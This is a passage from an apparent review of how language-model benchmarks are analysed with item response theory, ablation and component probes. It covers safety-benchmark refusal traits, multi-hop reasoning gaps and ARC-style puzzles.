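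WMDP asks about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 scored it so that a model did well by refusing or failing to give the answer, so the correlation of −0.89 means that models with weaker reasoning tended to look safer. To give a dangerous answer, a model must both know it and be willing to provide it, so an unsafe response shows both knowledge and willingness, apart from lucky guesses. Compound items usually make failures ambiguous, but here the successes are ambiguous, because a safe response could come from either ignorance or refusal.

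Some benchmarks mix different kinds of questions instead of combining several demands in one question. XSTest is split evenly between harmful requests and harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, which would explain its moderate correlations with both dimensions. WildJailbreak has 250 harmless prompts among its 2,250 questions, and those lean toward reasoning. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of questions would fix this mixing, but it wouldn't help when a single question makes several demands, as the one about Maria and John does.

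Ai2 also used the analysis to predict whether a model would answer a held-out question correctly, and was right 79% of the time. A baseline that used only each model's average score on the benchmark was right 70% of the time. That baseline ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second dimension helped. For ranking models on held-out questions, plain average scores did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

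The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks the analysis includes. This one used six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that the two main dimensions were reasoning and safety. A different selection might have separated knowledge from reasoning, or one kind of safety from another. Ai2 has released the trained model, so other researchers can examine its estimates for individual questions.

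### Whether refusal is a single trait

HarmBench's questions don't all measure the same thing, although it looks like a fairly pure safety benchmark in Ai2's table. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench prompts. Of these, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 placed the request in a longer context, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. They chose HarmBench because nearly every model passed nearly every prompt in the three similar datasets they considered.

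A statistical model with three correlated refusal abilities, one for each type of prompt, predicted held-out data better than a model with a single refusal ability. Its loss was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability version. Another single-ability version scored 0.470, but that probably reflects a poor fit, because a simpler version scored 0.330. Dividing the prompts into seven areas of harm instead of three types gave a similar loss of 0.255.

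The abilities for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, while the copyright ability had lower correlations with them, of 0.451 and 0.603. As with WMDP, a model can pass a copyright prompt by refusing or by not remembering the text. Stewart and colleagues suggest that memorisation explains most of the difference between models on these prompts. BenchMIRT also found that the copyright prompts were less closely related to safety than the other HarmBench prompts were.

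Removing the copyright prompts didn't completely solve the problem. Assuming two abilities still predicted the remaining answers better than assuming one in all five random splits of the data, but the average improvement was small, from 0.293 to 0.278. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that direct and contextual requests involve two different traits.

They also checked for DIF between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When they matched models on a single refusal score, 13 prompts favored one developer's models. When they matched on a separate score for each type of prompt, only one did. Most of the apparent differences may therefore have arisen because the single score mixed several abilities. But the separate scores come from the same prompts they were checking, so matching on them could also hide real differences between the developers' models. With only 21 OpenAI models and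 11 Anthropic models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Eight safety benchmarks and an assumption about items

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied a wider range of safety tests, with 192 models and eight benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for factors behind the eight abilities, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

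HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark, were at opposite ends of the refusal factor. This supports the view that refusal and over-refusal largely reflect one trait scored in opposite directions. Averaging the two scores can therefore cancel out the trait that both benchmarks measure.

The third factor may partly reflect a scoring method. It depends mainly on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a test about health. The researchers scored only these two benchmarks by string matching, which looks for particular text in a response. Scoring both with a language model would help show whether the factor is about contextual harm.

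The more important issue for compound items is that the method assumes each item rewards at most one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the example of a harm question that also rewards truthfulness. The ability estimate from that question's benchmark would mix the two, which could distort the factors.

To check whether their results depended on the assumption, they also fitted an exploratory multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) model, which doesn't require it. Adding a second ability greatly improved its predictions for new language models, a third helped less, and a fourth helped only slightly. When they combined the items' weights by benchmark, the pattern resembled the original one, so they concluded that the assumption did not explain their results.

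That is good evidence about whole benchmarks but weaker evidence about individual items. A benchmark may have hundreds of questions, so a few dozen that test two abilities could have little effect on the combined weights. An evaluator who wants to explain a failure on one of those questions would still need to know which questions test both abilities.

### A nearly one-dimensional benchmark

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) ran a confirmatory analysis of 1,000 open-weight models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They used the benchmark designers' division of the questions into 3,153 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 on other subjects, and modeled a separate ability for each group.

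For most purposes, the two groups of questions measure the same thing. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. Modeling two abilities instead of one still improved predictions of held-out answers by a statistically clear 243.6 units of log-likelihood. But there were about 700,000 held-out answers (5% of about 14 million), so the gain was about 0.00035 per answer. On average, this raised the probability assigned to the actual result by about 0.035% of its value.

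Paquin and Jain argue that MMLU mainly measures factual recall and gives too little weight to reasoning. The two abilities, one for STEM questions and one for non-STEM questions, can't establish this because the grouping doesn't reliably separate reasoning from recall. As they acknowledge, college biology is in the STEM group but requires a lot of recall, and formal logic is in the non-STEM group but requires reasoning. If most questions in both groups require some knowledge and some reasoning, the two abilities would be strongly correlated even if knowledge and reasoning were quite different.

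They also tried to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its text, such as the number of named entities and the length of its chain of logical steps. The features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty, so they reveal little about what most questions require. Questions with a higher density of named entities tended to be harder in STEM subjects but not in others, which is some evidence that STEM and non-STEM questions make different demands.

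The practical effect of using a single score is also uncertain. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 22% were not among the top 50 on STEM questions. But the figure was 14.4% for random sets of the same number of questions, and 22.4% for random sets built from whole subjects. Most of the disagreement may therefore come from using fewer questions or a narrower range of subjects rather than from a separate STEM ability.

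The gap between a model's two standardised abilities was usually small (standard deviation 0.19), but a few models were much more uneven. Qwen2-72B was 0.88 higher on STEM, so its overall score understates its STEM ability.

### Weakening an ability inside a model

All of these audits compare different models. Another method, called ablation, is to damage part of a single model and see which benchmark scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this for ten abilities in *Benchmark Profiling*, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge.

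For each ability, they used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten volunteers who reviewed a sample chose the intended ability for 92.2% of the questions. The researchers then estimated how important each of the tested model's internal weights was for answering the questions:

$$I_j \approx \left|\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial w_j}\, w_j\right|$$

This approximates how much the model's error on those questions would change if weight $w_j$ were set to zero. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers to zero, leaving its attention layers intact, and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. (Damaging the attention layers as well made the model incoherent.) The impact score is the fraction of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost:

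$$\text{Impact} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

For example, if accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 65% to 61%, the impact is 4/40, or 0.10. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), logic questions about short passages (LogiQA) and writing code (HumanEval).

| Weakened ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval |
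|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 |

Weakening long-term knowledge lowered performance on GSM8K more than weakening quantitative reasoning did, even though GSM8K consists of mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels such as "math" and "logic" don't fully describe what the questions require. They also interpret the negative scores as evidence that irrelevant abilities can interfere with performance.

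The negative scores may be noise. On a four-choice test like LogiQA, an impact of −0.010 is a gain of at most 0.75 percentage points. Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. The paper separately reports that weakening quantitative reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%. By the paper's own formula, that is an impact of 0.040, but its table lists 0.060. On a set of factual questions, weakening recall of the supplied text lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, which is an impact of 0.33, but the published figure is 0.088. These discrepancies make it hard to trust small differences in impact between abilities.

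The researchers found broadly similar profiles in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare this with a reference value of 0.5, but two random profiles would usually score higher than that by their formula. The similarity is therefore weak evidence on whether the results would hold for other models.

### Comparing correlations with ablation

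Correlations can reveal only abilities that differ between models, so a correlational audit would miss subtraction if every model were perfect at it. Ablation could reveal that the iodine question requires subtraction, because a model that lost the ability to subtract would start getting the question wrong.

Ablation also provides causal evidence, which correlations alone do not. BBQ scores might correlate with reasoning because the questions require reasoning, or because developers who train their models to reason well also work harder to reduce bias. If damaging certain weights lowers a model's BBQ score, the model's performance on BBQ depends on those weights.

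It is less clear that the damaged weights correspond to one ability. The same weights can contribute to several abilities, and Kim and colleagues expected some overlap among the ten they studied. One question asks how many minutes a worker walks in five days if he walks for five minutes in each of eight working hours a day. The intact model correctly answered 200, and a damaged one answered 12,000 because it multiplied the five minutes of walking by the number of minutes worked each day instead of the number of hours. This error could be a failure of quantitative reasoning, of reading, or of keeping track of units.

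The evidence would be more convincing if two abilities mattered for different benchmarks, because general damage to the model couldn't easily explain that pattern. The table has a possible example. Weakening long-term knowledge hurt HumanEval much more than weakening deductive reasoning did, while weakening deductive reasoning hurt LogiQA more. But the effects on LogiQA were tiny, so the experiment would need repeating with more questions, and with random sets of weights removed for comparison.

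A correlational audit can include closed models because it needs only their answers, but it requires many models with different strengths. Ablation works on one model at a time but requires access to its weights. Kim and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Both methods can be applied to individual questions, but neither is enough to explain a particular wrong answer. Suppose a model wrongly says that John is the strong one. A correlational audit might show that models with weaker reasoning miss this question more often, and ablation might show that damaging weights used in reasoning makes a model more likely to miss it. The model could still have chosen John because of a stereotype.

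## Testing each part of a compound item on its own

To find out why a model got a compound question wrong, an evaluator can use component probes, which are separate questions that each test one part of the item. The iodine question has three natural probes: the year Courtois discovered iodine, the year the model's training data ends, and 2025 minus 1811. If a model answers 212 to the full question, and answers the probes with 1811, 2023 and 214, it was probably wrong about its cutoff.

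Probes also help interpret scores over many questions. In the earlier example, success rates of 90% on dates, 60% on the cutoff and 95% on subtraction predicted a score of about 51% if the parts were independent, and between 45% and 60% if they weren't. If the model scored 30%, the full questions probably require something the probes don't test. If it scored 75%, it probably often reaches the right answer without one of the parts. Both conclusions assume that each part is as hard inside the full question as it is alone, which is often false.

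### Multicomponent models

In psychometrics, Whitely (1980), in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests*, divided test items into subtasks and used people's answers to the subtasks to identify the component abilities. Each component has its own Rasch model, the one-ability formula that gives every item the same discrimination. Whitely's model multiplies the components' chances of success to get the chance of a right answer to the full item.

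This is the conjunctive rule again, with the subtasks providing the pure items needed to separate the abilities.

*Multicomponent Latent Trait Models* applies this rule to tasks with stages. For two stages, the formula is

$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{stage 1}) \times P(\text{stage 2} \mid \text{stage 1 correct})$$

The last term is the chance that the model completes stage 2 after getting stage 1 right, which may differ from its chance of answering the stage 2 question on its own. A probe can approximate this conditional chance by including the correct result of stage 1. For example, "What is 2025 minus 1811?" gives the model both years.

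Whitely later extended the method under the name Embretson. *A General Latent Trait Model for Response Processes* combines it with a model that explains an item's difficulty by its features. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, written with Yang, adapts it to achievement tests and other broad tests whose items don't all have the same components.

### The four patterns of sub-answers

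Multi-hop questions are well suited to component probes because they divide fairly cleanly into simpler questions. "On which continent is Limonese Creole spoken?" combines "In which country is Limonese Creole spoken?" with "On which continent is Costa Rica?" A model can get one, both or neither of these right.

| Opening question | Final question | Likely explanation if the whole is wrong | Likely explanation if the whole is right |
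|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model failed to combine the facts or misread the question | The model combined the facts |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the opening fact | It used a shortcut or needed only part of the opening answer |
| Right | Wrong | It lacks the final fact | It guessed, or the final probe was harder than the step it tested |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks both facts, and its ability to combine them is untested | It guessed or had memorised the whole answer |

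Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, measured how often each pattern led to the correct answer. They tested UnifiedQA, which answered from memory, and RAG, which received passages containing the answers mixed with irrelevant passages. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

When the models answered both parts correctly, UnifiedQA got the whole question right 85% of the time and RAG 88%. If knowing the parts were enough, these figures would be close to 100%. One question asked who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona beer is made. One model correctly answered "Mexico" and "Felipe Calderón" to the separate parts, but answered the whole question with "Juan Manuel Santos", then president of Colombia.

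When UnifiedQA got only the final part of a question right, it still answered the whole question correctly 46% of the time, and RAG did so 75% of the time. Both should have failed nearly every time. For example, one model wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts as the winner of the 2006 NFC championship in American football. But when asked which stadium the champions play in, it correctly answered CenturyLink Field, the home of the Seattle Seahawks.

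Not all of these successes required a shortcut. One opening question asked who led France in 2012, and the expected answer listed both Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. The model named only Sarkozy, so the graders marked it wrong, even though the full question required only Sarkozy.

Jiang and colleagues also fed each model's own answer to the opening question into the final question. UnifiedQA got 32.2% right this way, compared with 31.4% when it answered the whole question at once. Its final answers under the two methods matched on only 36.1% of the questions, so the similar averages don't show that the model followed the same steps both times.

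### Right answers that skip a step

Some questions look compound but can be answered in an easier way. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten paragraphs. The question writers intended readers to combine information from two of the paragraphs.

The researchers built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't connect facts from different paragraphs. It still scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The best model they compared it with scored 70.

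People could skip steps too. Two groups answered the same 200 questions, all meant to require an intermediate fact. Graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82 without one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs.

One question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was established to protect. A reader was supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, then find their former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided was about an animal, so the reader could find the name there without the first step.

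Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by hand:

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both steps | 27% |
| Irrelevant paragraphs are too easy to rule out | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to find the answer | 26% |
| Was never a two-step question | 8% |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous answer key | 4% |

Whether an item is compound can depend on the material around it. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones that were more likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67 to 47. The score rose to 60 after they retrained the model on similarly misleading paragraphs, apparently because it had learned new shortcuts.

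Correct answers to compound items can be ambiguous, as well as wrong ones. A model that passes a two-step question may not have completed both steps, even if it also passes a separate test of each step. An evaluator can check this by withholding one of the supposedly necessary facts. If the model still answers correctly, the question may not have needed that fact.

### Knowing the facts but failing to combine them

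A model has a compositionality gap when it knows the facts that a question requires but fails to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with describing this gap. By this standard, the two models from 2022 had gaps of 15% and 12%.

Karmim and colleagues produced a much larger gap by controlling what their models learned. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birthday, a university, a friend, an enemy and several other attributes, and trained small language models from scratch on biographies of these people. In one kind of two-step question, the model had to give the birthday of a person's friend without being told the friend's name.

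In one test, a model correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-step questions. If combining the facts added no errors, a model with 97% accuracy on each step would answer at least 94% of the two-step questions correctly. Increasing the model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

The models had to answer immediately, without first writing down the friend's name. A model that writes out its reasoning can split the question into two single-fact questions, so this result is weak evidence of how such a model would perform. But it does show that a model can answer every probe correctly and still fail nearly every full question.

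*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could write out their reasoning. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 1,500 problems covering Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. The problems require about four to five separate facts or steps on average. The researchers asked about each fact ten times and counted it as known if the most common response was correct.

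The researchers also used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning contained every required fact. On programming problems, after they gave o4-mini the facts it had lacked, its reasoning contained every required fact in 77.0% of attempts. Only 40.6% of attempts both contained every fact and produced a working program, so about 47% of the attempts that contained every fact still failed.

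Failure to combine facts may not explain all of this. TRACK's programming facts describe how to use particular software functions, but a working program also needs correct logic. An evaluator who leaves a requirement off the list of parts will mistake failures on that requirement for failures to combine the other parts.

Feng and colleagues also found right answers with incomplete reasoning. Without any supplied facts, GPT-4.1-mini answered 49.8% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but it gave both a right answer and reasoning that contained every required fact in only 22.9% of cases. A model might reach the right answer through a wrong fact, for example by naming a former prime minister whose spouse was born in the same place as the current prime minister's spouse. Some of the other right answers may have come from valid reasoning that the judge failed to recognise.

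### Why multiplying the parts' scores can mislead

The simplest way to predict performance on compound questions is to multiply the success rates of the parts. The results from 2022 show how far off this can be:

| Model | Opening question | Final question | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 32.9% | 49.1% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| RAG | 58.7% | 65.1% | 38.2% | 60.3% |

Both models did much better on whole questions than the product predicts, likely in part because some topics are easier than others. A model that answers the opening question correctly is then also more likely to answer the final one correctly. But topic difficulty can't fully explain the gap, because both models scored slightly higher on whole questions than on their weaker part, which the conjunctive rule doesn't allow. In at least some of the successes, the model must have used a shortcut or failed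 a probe that was stricter than necessary.

Allowing several attempts can cause the opposite error. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gets two attempts at a task with two independent parts, each of which it solves 50% of the time.

On any one attempt, the model has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of solving both parts. Its chance of doing so at least once in two attempts is

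$$1-(1-0.25)^2 = 0.4375$$

If an evaluator instead tests the parts separately, the model has a 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 chance of solving each one within two attempts. Multiplying these gives

$$0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$$

The 12.5-point difference arises even though the model has no trouble combining the parts. On separate tests, it can solve one part on its first attempt and the other on its second, but on the full task it has to solve both in the same attempt.

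The difference can be much larger with harder parts and more attempts. With a 10% success rate on each part and eight attempts, the model has about a 57% chance of solving each part separately. The product of these chances is 32%, but the model has only an 8% chance of solving the full task. An evaluator could easily mistake this gap for a severe failure to combine the parts.

Asking each probe only once creates another problem if the model's answers vary. If the model in the iodine example gets all three probes right, it still has only a 51% chance of answering the full question correctly on a new, independent attempt. An evaluator who treated each correct answer to a probe as proof of stable knowledge would find a compositionality gap of 49% in a model that combines facts perfectly.

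Jiang and colleagues avoided this source of variation by making their models always choose the most likely next word. TRACK addresses it by giving models ten attempts at each fact. Feng and colleagues found that a model's answers about a given fact were usually almost all right or almost all wrong, which makes it more reasonable to divide facts into known and unknown.

### Is a part equally difficult on its own?

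A model's success rate on one part of a task can change when that part is tested alone, even if it doesn't depend on the other parts. Liu and colleagues paired unrelated mathematics problems and tested four DeepSeek models on the second problem of each pair. The models solved it 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first problem's answer, and 57.2% when the prompt included that answer.

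The problems were unrelated, so the first answer shouldn't have helped with the second. The instructions also differed between the prompts, which may explain the improvement. Either way, the result makes it harder for an evaluator to treat the success rate on the second problem as a single number.

Length limits can also make the full task harder. In the same study, models had 10,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total when they solved both problems in one response, but 10,240 for each problem when they solved them in stages. A model could therefore run out of tokens on the full task even if it could solve both problems separately.

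Badly designed probes can exaggerate the difference. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested six models on questions about clinical trials and patients. The models read a short description and decided whether a statement followed from it ("entailment"), conflicted with it ("contradiction") or did neither ("neutral"). They paired each question with two true-or-false probes, one stating the relevant medical principle correctly and the other incorrectly.

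| Type of question | Accuracy on main questions | Accuracy on probes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a treatment caused an outcome | 46% | 93% |
| Whether a drug, dose and patient fit together | 5% | 96% |
| Whether evidence supports a diagnosis | 24% | 93% |
| How serious a risk is | 9% | 86% |

Averaged across the models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, the results are 92% for the probes and 21% for the main questions, although the paper gives the second figure as 25%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary medical knowledge but can't use it reliably.

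The probes don't support such a strong conclusion, because they supply much of the reasoning that the main questions leave to the model. One main question describes a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and states that she can expect better blood sugar control, lower cardiovascular risk and long-term kidney protection. To reject this statement, a model has to notice the kidney disease, recall that it makes the dose dangerous and decide how the danger affects the expected benefits.

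The corresponding probe states that the dose is contraindicated because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of a dangerous side effect, so the model only has to agree. A better test of its knowledge would be to ask which doses of metformin are safe for someone with this level of kidney function.

The answer key is also questionable. In one question, 40% of wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with a cream, but there was no comparison group. The model had to judge the statement that the cream speeds up healing. The description doesn't settle whether this is true, so the answer is "neutral" by the paper's definition, and the paper describes a model's "neutral" answer as correct. But its template for these questions gives "contradiction" as the right answer, so a model that reasoned perfectly could be marked wrong.

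The metformin question has a similar problem, because a dangerous dose might still lower the patient's blood sugar. The models' overall accuracy was well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, and they gave the same answer to a question about 87% of the time. Consistent reasoning errors could produce this pattern, but so could a consistent difference between how the models and the answer key interpret "contradiction". Counting the "neutral" answers would help distinguish these explanations.

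The study is also small, with only ten examples of each type of question. The researchers ran each example ten times, which gives a good estimate of how consistently a model answers that example but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

### Separate tests for separate failures

Another approach is to write a separate set of questions for each kind of failure. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 9,448 questions designed to show why language models produce false or unsupported answers. Its four sets cover missing knowledge, incorrect knowledge, reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions. The reasoning questions are meant to contain all the information needed to solve them.

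The researchers tested 24 models. These are some of the error rates:

| Model | Missing knowledge | Incorrect knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.0% | 25.5% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

The error rates depend on how hard the questions in each set are, so they don't establish that reasoning is the main weakness of all three models. Harder knowledge questions could easily reverse the order. Comparisons between models on the same set are safer. An evaluator who has seen Llama's reasoning errors might suspect its reasoning when it fails a compound question, but PRISM doesn't test that question's own parts, so it can't show what went wrong.

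Some sets also test more than the capacity they are meant to isolate. The instruction set includes 300 questions labelled "math reasoning", and the reasoning set includes 233 programming tasks, which require some knowledge of programming. Models that did well on the incorrect-knowledge set also tended to do well on the reasoning set, and this correlation was stronger than for any other pair of sets. This could be because the questions overlap or because developers who improve one ability usually improve the other.

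An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence that the sets measure different things. After the researchers trained it on worked solutions to mathematics problems, its error rate on PRISM's mathematics set fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. But its error rate rose from 43.2% to 67.0% on the incorrect knowledge set and from 35.3% to 61.9% on the instructions set. The training may have damaged the model's knowledge, or it may have taught the model to write long solutions even when a short answer was needed. In the latter case, a single formatting problem could have raised the error rate on several sets.

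### Is combining the parts an ability of its own?

If a model passes every probe but fails the full question, the reason may be that combining the parts is an additional ability. Jiang and colleagues' training experiments offer some support for this. They trained the same models on single questions alone, on single questions plus joined pairs of them, or on single questions plus real two-step questions.

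| Model | Training questions | Opening question | Final question | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | Single | 33.3% | 49.3% | 17.0% |
| UnifiedQA | Single and joined pairs | 31.9% | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| UnifiedQA | Single and two-step | 32.9% | 49.1% | 33.3% |
| RAG | Single | 59.8% | 68.6% | 34.0% |
| RAG | Single and joined pairs | 61.1% | 64.1% | 53.9% |
| RAG | Single and two-step | 58.7% | 65.1% | 60.3% |

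Training on two-step questions nearly doubled the scores on whole questions but had little effect on scores for the parts. The models must therefore have learned something the probes didn't measure. They could have learned to combine facts, understand longer questions, or find shortcuts.

Dividing the score on whole questions by the product of the parts' scores gives an unreliable measure of how often a model combines the parts successfully, because any error in the product's assumptions also affects the ratio. For the fully trained UnifiedQA, the ratio is 33.3/16.2, or about 2.1, which is impossible for a success rate. Even a plausible ratio like 0.8, which would imply that the model combines the parts successfully 80% of the time, could be wrong.

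It is also unclear how general such an ability would be. Karmim and colleagues added two-step facts about some of their invented people to the training text. In the most successful version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about these people, including people it hadn't seen in the later question-answering training. For people who had appeared only in simple biographies, it still got only 1% of two-step questions right, though it got 82% of questions about their individual facts right.

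The model had apparently learned to combine facts only about particular people. Even for the people in the two-step training text, it answered only 1% of three-step questions correctly. An evaluator who labelled its 76% score "ability to combine facts" would greatly overestimate how well it could answer questions about new people or questions with one more step.

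## Changing one demand while holding the others fixed

An evaluator can keep the whole question and make one of its demands easier, whereas a component probe tests one part of the question alone. If the model does better on the easier version, that demand was limiting its performance. With the iodine question, the evaluator could add "Your training data ends in 2025" to the prompt, so the model only has to recall the date of the discovery and subtract.

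The earlier model gets dates right 90% of the time, subtractions 95% and its own cutoff 60%. Telling it the cutoff raises its score from 51.3% to 85.5%, while telling it the date of the discovery raises the score only to 57%, so the cutoff is the larger obstacle.

However, the size of each gain depends on what the prompt already contains. The date adds 5.7 percentage points on its own but 9.5 points when the prompt already includes the cutoff. An evaluator who adds several kinds of help in a fixed order can therefore make the later ones look more important. Testing every combination would avoid this problem.

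Help that makes no difference is harder to interpret. If a model never gets its cutoff right, it will still score zero when told the date of the discovery, even if it didn't know that date. Help can also add a demand, such as reading the long list of facts that Huang and colleagues gave to their planning model. A change meant to ease one demand may also ease others, and most of the disagreement among researchers who have tried this method on language models has been about that problem.

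### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, point out that either can exist without the other. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look toward an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name. A test that required them to speak would wrongly suggest that they know no words.

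Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They stress that reducing auxiliary demands differs from making a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the test still measures arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a different demand.

They gave 13 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of each of four tests. In two of the tests, the more demanding version required the model to produce an answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed set of answers. One question says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and asks for the price of the coat. (The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50.)

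The other two tests were about language. In the more demanding version of the grammar test, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They made a similar comparison in the fourth test, where the task was to predict the last word of a passage.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant in every test except the one with the chair and coat. Hu and Frank also used two of the tests to evaluate OLMo 7B at different points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

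Part of this pattern would appear even if small models had no hidden ability. A model that doesn't understand the chair and coat question at all may still prefer $1.50 to $3 half the time, but it will almost never produce $1.50 on its own. So the gap is large for a model that can't do the task and small for one that nearly always succeeds. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both versions. The gap shrank with size there too, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

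### Puzzles that test both seeing and reasoning

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a transformation in a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed ARC to measure reasoning while relying very little on learned knowledge. People find the puzzles fairly easy, and researchers often took the low scores of earlier models as evidence of weak reasoning.

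Wang, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (December 2025) that the models' main difficulty was seeing the pictures. They tested this with a two-stage pipeline. In the perception stage, a model that accepts images describes each picture in words, seeing only one at a time so that it can't compare them and give away the rule. In the reasoning stage, a model receives the pictures and the descriptions and solves the puzzle.

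The researchers used three sets of puzzles in the style of ARC. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler transformations. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings, only one of which shares some concept, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up and asks what a new combination would do. In the first experiment, the same model did both stages:

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
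|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

In the second experiment, on ACRE, a strong perceiver (GPT-4o) described the pictures and a weak reasoner (LLaVA-1.5) solved the puzzles. The success rate rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o by itself. LLaVA's original 22% is therefore a poor measure of how well it can reason from a good description. The study doesn't report the opposite combination, with LLaVA describing and GPT-4o reasoning, which would have shown how much a better reasoner helps when the descriptions are poor.

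### Do written descriptions also make the reasoning easier?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in the first experiment solely to perception. They argue that describing each picture separately does not help the model find the rule, and that the extra text might even make this slightly harder. Because each picture is described separately, the descriptions cannot state the rule, but they can still help with the reasoning in less obvious ways.

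In one of the ARC puzzles the researchers discuss, the position of the yellow cell in a small four-cell block in the corner indicates how far to rotate a green shape. A description that mentions where the yellow cell is within the block has already singled out the clue, and deciding which features matter is arguably part of the reasoning. The researchers also prompted the describing model to attend to the kinds of features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, and the rules of these puzzles are about such features.

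The two-stage model also produces much more text before it answers, which could help regardless of what it is shown. Descriptions that listed the colour of every cell would be just as accurate but would not identify any objects, so comparing them with the original descriptions would help to separate these explanations.

The researchers' own motivating example shows how hard it is to change perception alone. They note that people find an ARC puzzle much harder as rows of numbers than as a picture. People can still see the numbers clearly, but the shapes and their relationships are no longer obvious, and it is debatable whether finding them counts as perception or reasoning.

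### Blaming the earliest error

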